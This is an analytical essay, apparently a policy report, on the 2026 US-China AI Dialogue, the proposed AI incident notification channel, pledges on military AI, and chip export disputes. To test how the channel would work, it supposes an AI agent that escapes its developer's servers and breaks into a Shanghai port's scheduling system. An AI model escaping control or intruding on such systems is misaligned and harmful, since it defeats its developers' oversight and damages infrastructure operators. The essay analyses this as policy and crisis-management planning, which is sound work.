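In Beijing, the presidents did more on trade than on AI. They chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints much of a later White House fact sheet. Four months after the visit, the timing, participants and agenda of the AI dialogue were still unsettled, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

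### New York and Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent then told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the two sides might hold another round in about two months. He added that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Bessent had warned in the spring about AI-enabled attacks on American banks, which may be why he took up a subject so far from the Treasury's usual work.

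Beijing called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, which suggests that it saw the talks as a new start within the trade relationship rather than a second round of the Geneva talks.

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI, which he calls "super intelligence" or SI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He added that this was China's position too. Xi, by contrast, said publicly at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage AI well and to keep it under human control.

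Chinese state media emphasised the word "manage". A social media account run by the state broadcaster pointed out that Xi had spoken only of more cooperation or dialogue in other fields, according to Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore. The account took "manage" to refer to misuse and loss of control.

In the talks, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other" and should jointly prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*. His remark about guarding against each other is probably also about export controls, since withholding the best chips from a country is a way of guarding against it.

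### The September texts line by line

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese government published eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day on the websites of the foreign ministry and the State Council. The American wording in this table comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese government's English wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

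| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
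| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

The two versions are so similar, apart from the last row, that officials must have drafted them together, as they did with the sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima. Both sides evidently paid attention to wording elsewhere too. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both governments had put "respect" before "fairness" and "reciprocity".

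The White House wrote "by" November and the Chinese text said "in" November, so a meeting in October would have fit the White House wording but not the Chinese. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so both apparently counted New York as the first. The Chinese wording reported by Lianhe Zaobao uses *duihua*, or "dialogue", which points to a session of the new Dialogue itself, while the English "exchange" could cover almost any conversation about AI.

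The name "superintelligence" could cause more trouble, because AI researchers usually reserve it for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover an ordinary AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing for now, but a later American official could adopt the narrower meaning without changing the text.

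Beijing did not object to the American term, but it did not confirm that Xi had accepted it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus as the technology developed.

The governments agreed on little. A dialogue to "exchange views" requires officials only to meet and talk. Neither passage names a particular risk, so both contain less about frontier dangers than the Bletchley Declaration did three years earlier. The governments did not promise to test models, share results or report on their progress. The incident channel was the only new practical measure.

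The Chinese text lists AI seventh of eight points, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. A separate paragraph at the end says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This could also matter for AI. If an unmanned ship went out of control near a foreign coast, the two militaries' officers would need to speak to each other, and a channel run by economic officials might be too slow.

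#### What each side wanted to discuss

A commentary by China Economic Net, a state-run business site, suggested an agenda for the Dialogue on 1 October. It proposed that the two countries improve safety assessments, set limits on how people use AI, keep systems controllable and deal with sudden hazards, partly by sharing experience and making joint assessments. It listed disinformation, privacy leaks, discrimination and malicious misuse as risks, and criticised barriers to trade and technology. Safety specialists could use much of this agenda, but the commentary does not mention biological weapons or agents that escape their developers' control.

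Trump was less interested in sharing. On 26 September, according to CBS News, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Refusing to share would limit any serious discussion of risk, because the most useful evidence about dangerous behaviour comes from tests of the newest models, which he wanted to protect.

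### How an incident channel would work

The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is a closer model for the channel than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which journalists compared it. Governments adopted the convention after the Chernobyl disaster, and it requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could affect them. China and the United States both belong to it. Radiation is easy to detect across a border, and Swedish instruments picked up Chernobyl's before Moscow acknowledged the accident. An AI incident may be harder to detect, and the country affected may not be able to tell an accident from an attack.

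Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS in Beijing, said a channel would need named contacts on each side, a way of classifying incidents, and procedures for emergency communication. It would also need companies to report to their own governments and some protection for secrets.

#### An example

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that should work only on the company's own servers. At ten o'clock one winter morning in California, the agent escapes those servers and breaks into the scheduling system of a container port near Shanghai. The cranes stop, and the port's engineers trace the intrusion to an American IP address.

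The first problem is **reporting at home**. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident it has not heard of. The company has to notice that the agent is missing, work out where it went and tell an American official, preferably within the hour. Its lawyers may advise it to wait, because a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The government could require companies to report such incidents or offer leniency to those that report quickly. Manoj Harjani of RSIS told Lim and Kok that the proposal had no role for the private sector. This is a serious gap, because companies run most of the systems that could cause an incident.

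An official then has to decide whether the case meets the **threshold** for an alert. The only criterion Bessent mentioned was a threat to national security. A halted port probably qualifies. If the agent had only read the port's schedules and left without disrupting anything, an American official might think the intrusion too minor to report, while a Chinese official who discovered it later might suspect spying. The governments could avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance on what requires an alert, such as an agent entering a foreign bank, hospital, port or power grid, or a developer being unable to stop its agent. Too low a threshold would overwhelm the staff with routine break-ins, while too high a threshold would delay alerts until after the damage was done.

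It is now two in the morning in Beijing, so the channel needs staff who work at night. The person who answers must understand the message and know who can reach the port. A vice-premier's office could order the port to cooperate but might not be able to interpret a computer log. A technical centre would have the opposite problem. Each side would probably need both kinds of office, and an interpreter who knows the vocabulary.

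The Americans must also decide how much to reveal. A useful alert would include which system the agent entered and when, whether the agent is still running and how the port's engineers can recognise it. The alert could leave out how the company built the model, but Beijing would still learn that an American model can break into a Chinese port. Washington would learn something about the port's defences from any reply. Agreeing on a short standard form could minimise these disclosures. The two sides could also promise not to use the information for spying, though neither could easily check that the other had complied.

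After the alert, the company shuts down the agent, the port disconnects the affected machines, and each side confirms what it has done. Chinese officials still have to judge whether the story is true, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message as an excuse. A warning that arrived before the port's engineers noticed anything, with details they could confirm, would be much more convincing than an explanation sent after China complained. The governments might also agree to wait a few hours before retaliating, and to exchange a fuller report once the system was safe.

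An incident could be harder to report in the other direction. If a Chinese company published an open-weight model and someone in a third country used it to run an agent that broke into an American hospital, the developer would not know about it, and Beijing could honestly have nothing to report. Leading Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so a channel that relies on developers to tell their governments would miss many incidents involving Chinese models.

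#### What the governments have left undefined

Most of this example is guesswork, because the September texts contain only one sentence about the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The texts also don't name the offices at either end or specify when the channel will open or whether alerts are mandatory. Neither text requires companies to report anything.

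These are large omissions, though it is normal for leaders to announce a channel before officials have worked out the details. If officials did work them out, the channel could take the two countries further than any of their earlier texts on AI. Common rules for reporting incidents would be a shared safety measure, the third level of convergence. Each country could also use its own networks to partly check the claims in the other's alerts.

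### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November, in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the APEC summit. Afterwards the two sides made three different claims about AI. Only one of them appears in the Chinese government's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Claim | Source | In the Chinese account? |
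|---|---|---|
| The two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI together and keep it under human control | Xi, in the written account | Yes, as Xi's own view |
| Humans should be involved in military decisions made by AI | Bessent, in a television interview | No |
| The two presidents will set up "joint guardrails" | Trump, at a White House briefing on 20 November | No |

Xinhua distinguishes between what Xi said and what both sides agreed. It reports that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for the relationship as a whole, but it places the sentence on AI among Xi's remarks. It doesn't say that Trump accepted the point, and it doesn't mention the AI Dialogue or the incident channel.

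#### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent described a much broader understanding than the one in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Rediff, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

These are two different rules. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. Putting AI in control of such a gun would break the first rule, which covers "any" military decision, but might not break the second, because shooting down one missile is arguably not a major action. The first rule also does not define "involved", just as the Lima statement did not define human control.

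A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work in practice. Compliance would be at least as hard to check as it is for the Lima statement, since the principle would apply to many more weapons. The presidents may well have discussed the principle, and Xi's general call for human control is compatible with it. But China has not made the same commitment in writing, so Bessent's interview alone would not be fair grounds for accusing China of breaking its word.

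#### Trump's "joint guardrails"

On 20 November Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ, called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies. Less than two months earlier, he had ruled out slowing AI development. Since then, he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of a growing number of technology outages in the United States.

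Trump described something the presidents were going to do. NPR found no details about what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. On the day of the meeting, BigGo Finance, a site that aggregates financial news, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article gives no more detail and is weaker evidence than Trump's own words. A guardrail could be anything from a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, which would repeat what the two countries said in Lima, to a test that every frontier model must pass before release.

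If the announcement led to such a test, it would be the most important result of the talks so far. Until then, it is better evidence about Trump than about China. He had spent much of the year dismissing fears about AI and now thought it useful to tell Americans that he was arranging limits with Xi.

#### The November exchange

The Korea Times had assumed in September that the "next exchange" would happen when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They did discuss AI there, so an American official could count that conversation as the promised exchange. The conversation is harder to count as a session of the Chinese government's "AI Dialogue", because Xinhua does not describe it as one and the two presidents, who also had Taiwan, trade and fentanyl to discuss, could hardly have compared evidence about AI risks in any depth.

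Neither Xinhua's account nor NPR's report mentions a separate session between officials, but both date from before the end of November, so one could have taken place later that month. The presidents also planned to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The summit was an obvious occasion to put the guardrails in writing, or at least to name the officials who would draft them.

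### The chip rule and the accusations of copying

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bessent confirmed the general policy in the television interview in which he described the agreement on military AI. The next day Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips". He said he would also accept selling it none, but that China would then make its own.

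American policy on chips was not fully settled. According to NPR, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling them to China, while Bessent took a harder line. He Lifeng was therefore discussing AI safety with Bessent, one of the cabinet members least inclined to sell China the chips it wanted. Bessent's position could help the talks in Washington, because his critics would find it difficult to call him soft on China. It also gave Beijing little reason to expect better chips in return for cooperating on safety.

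China's public reaction in Shenzhen was restrained compared with its protests to the Biden administration. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention chips and, on trade, quotes Xi only as asking the two sides to "address each other's concerns". He may have been more direct in private. He was also hosting an international summit, and the trade truce, which the two governments had extended by two months in September, was due to expire in January.

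The two governments were also arguing over whether Chinese companies had copied American models. On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent met He, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to do so. The companies had allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", and Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

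The dispute makes an incident channel harder to run. A useful alert about an American agent might have to describe behaviour that its developer would rather keep from competitors. An American company that believes Beijing helped its rivals copy its models will not want the government to pass on such details. Washington would also need reports from the Chinese companies it has accused, because their models are among those most likely to be involved in an incident. Those companies might fear that American agencies would use the reports against them.

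George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, expected that later sessions of the dialogue could cover distillation and military uses. It might be better to keep distillation out of the incident channel, because a dispute over intellectual property there could delay an urgent message.

### Are the talks worth having?

Chen called the New York meeting a success because both sides had committed to continuing the dialogue, and he expected substance only once they trusted each other more. But a promise to meet again is a weak sign of progress, because people said much the same after Geneva in 2024 and there was no second round.

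Sun made a stronger case for the incident channel, arguing that it doesn't require trust, only that both sides admit they share certain weaknesses. This seems right, since either government would want a warning before a runaway agent shut down one of its ports, whatever it thought of the other. A channel would also cost little and would not require either country to slow its AI development, which both have refused to do. According to Sun, a working channel would be the first mechanism between the two countries designed specifically for AI crises.

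Harjani also thought a notification system was easily achievable, but doubted that the two countries would use it effectively. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases Chinese officials had political reasons not to answer. An AI incident could give them such reasons again, particularly if it killed people.

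Harjani did not expect the talks to reduce competition between the two countries, because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage. He is very likely right, but a channel could be worthwhile without reducing competition. Washington and Moscow kept their hotline open while they built thousands of nuclear weapons. Harjani's objection applies more strongly to Trump's guardrails, which would have to restrict what companies do to have any effect.

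Another objection is that the announcements could do harm. Voters who hear that the two presidents have agreed on guardrails may assume the problem is in hand, and legislators may feel less pressure to pass laws of their own. This is a reason to publish what the two sides have agreed and to be blunt about what they haven't, but not a good reason to stop the talks.

The talks have so far survived more than might have been expected. The New York meeting went ahead despite the accusations of copying, and Xi discussed AI with Trump three days after the new chip rule. But Taiwan could be a harder test. In 2024 China suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island, and in September 2026 the Trump administration was still delaying the announcement of another sale, worth $14 billion, according to ChinaFile. If that sale went ahead, Beijing might also suspend the AI Dialogue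 and let the incident channel lapse when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

The two governments could reduce that risk by separating the channel from the trade talks and agreeing to keep it open during disputes. They could also test it regularly. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour so each side knew someone was there.
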